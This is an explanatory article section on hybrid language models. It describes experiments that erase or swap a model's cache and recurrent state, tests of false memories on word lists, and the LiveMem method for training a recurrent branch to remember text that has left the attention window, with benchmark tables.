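Erasing half of a model's state creates a condition that never occurs in normal use. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could cause part of the collapse, even if the remaining half contains the information. They therefore ran a second test, state-swap, in which the model has both kinds of state, but each comes from a different context.

In the key story, one context could say that the key is in the drawer and ask for answers in French, while the other could say that it is in the box and ask for German. If the model gets the cache from the first context and the recurrent state from the second, it should name the drawer in German.

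The real contexts had different small dictionaries and different language instructions. In at least 99% of answers from both small models, the value came from the context that supplied the cache and the language came from the context that supplied the recurrent state. The same was true of 98–100% of answers from Kimi Linear and 71–72% of answers from Falcon-H1-34B.

State-swap is more convincing than erasure because each half comes from a normal reading of a complete context, though no single text would produce the combination. It shows which half the model's output follows when the two disagree, but the other half may still contain the information. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that either half is empty, and they leave it to later work to train probes that could read the contents of each.

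One of their tests shows directly that the cache can hold information without controlling the model's behavior. They gave models an instruction such as "Answer only in French" and then asked them which language to use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name 90% of the time and its name in the requested language 5% of the time. With only the recurrent state, these figures were 10% and 95%. The smallest Falcon model didn't show this reversal, and the test covered only 20 languages.

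In terms of the three conditions, the instruction persisted in the cache and the model could access it when asked, but the model didn't use it to choose its language. An ordinary transformer has only a cache and follows such instructions easily, so caches in general aren't the problem. These hybrids seem to have learned to rely on the recurrent state to choose the language.

Such a test can easily go wrong, because much of the public software for hybrid models ignores a restored recurrent state, without an error message, when the question is passed in as several tokens at once. The model then answers as if it had never read the context, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the state holds no information. Afendulev and colleagues found this problem in one model and checked every model for it. The high scores on the language task are further evidence that the state did reach the model.

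All of these contexts were short, so the results don't show whether a language instruction at the start of a long conversation would still be in the recurrent state after 100,000 tokens, or whether the model would then rely on its cache.

### False memories in the recurrent state

Afendulev and colleagues also tested what the recurrent state keeps of a list when it can't return the items, using a method from research on human memory. A model reads a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and has to say whether the exact word "sleep" was in it. People often wrongly remember that it was.

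With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted 87% of the related words that were missing from the list, but only 10% of the unrelated ones. Falcon-H1-3B accepted 45% of the related words and 0% of the unrelated ones. With only the cache, the two models accepted 0% and 5% of the related words, but they also failed to recognise about 29% of the words that were in the list. The recurrent state seems to keep the general meaning of a list, much as the older LSTMs kept its topic.

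A second test used words built from parts of other words. After a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", the model was asked whether "sunlight" had appeared. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of these combined words, compared with 18% when only the first part had appeared and 5% when only the second had. For Falcon-H1-3B, the figures were 15%, 6% and 4%. Both models accepted a word more often when both its parts had appeared, but this effect was much weaker than that of related meanings, and both correctly rejected most of the combined words.

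The results for some other models are unclear. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 56% of unrelated missing words even with only its cache, so it apparently tended to answer yes regardless of the word. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of related words with either kind of state, and it accepted words like "sunlight" about as often when only one part had appeared as when both had. These tests are good evidence about the two small models, but not about hybrids in general.

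### Training a state for text that has gone

If a recurrent state fails to retrieve facts because attention always does it first, training could remove the text from attention's reach. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMem*, did this with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer. They added a recurrent branch to every attention layer and summed the two outputs:

output(t) = attention output(t) + recurrent output(t)

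The branch uses a newer version of Gated DeltaNet that has separate controls for erasing an old value and writing a new one. The branch's output starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did without the branch. The attention layers attend only to recent text and the system prompt, the instructions at the top of a conversation. When the window is full, the model deletes the oldest cache entries but keeps the recurrent state, which has already been updated with that text.

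The same deletion happens in training. The model reads a long history, loses most of it from its cache, and then has to answer questions about it. Training updates only the recurrent branch and keeps the original weights frozen. The branch learns first from correct answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering correctly.

Liu and colleagues found that training on questions about long documents required too little exact recall to teach the model to maintain its state, but it helped get the new branch working at the start. The best method began with these questions and then moved to a mixture with fewer of them. Letting the original layers adapt as well brought no clear benefit, possibly because they took over some of what the new branch should have learned.

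To see how much the carried state contributes, Liu and colleagues also ran the trained model without the earlier text, starting from an empty state. The table compares the trained model's results with and without the carried state to those of the original model, which also saw only the recent text.

| Test | Original model | LiveMem without the earlier text | LiveMem with the carried state |
|---|---|---|---|
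| Several Wikipedia questions at once | 33.6% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 25.5% | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| Long conversations (LongMemEval) | 22.4% | 29.4% | 30.2% |
| Long documents (∞Bench) | 11.7% | 22.2% | 25.1% |
| Long documents (NarrativeQA) | 31.3% | 35.7% | 37.1% |

LiveMem beat the original model on all five tests, but most of the improvement appeared even without the earlier text. On the Wikipedia questions, the extra training accounts for about 21 of the 25 points gained, and the carried state for about four. The carried state changed scores by −1.0 to +4.2 points across the six tests and two trained versions that Liu and colleagues report. But the extra training lowered accuracy on single questions from HotpotQA, which also uses Wikipedia, from 84.6% to 77.2%.

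A model can answer many of these questions from the recent text alone, so Liu and colleagues also selected LongMemEval questions for which all the relevant text had left the window. The original model got very few right. LiveMem's accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher and declined only slightly as the relevant text moved further back. Some of that gain may also come from the extra training, but the steady accuracy suggests that the state kept usable information well after the text had left the window.

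Keeping the old text still worked better for specific facts. On the full LongMemEval test, a system that stored the conversation and searched it for relevant passages scored 54.8%, compared with 30.2% for LiveMem. The search system did worse on Wikipedia questions, scoring 39.9% on HotpotQA. Unlike NoteBank, it could use the question to choose which passages to keep in view.
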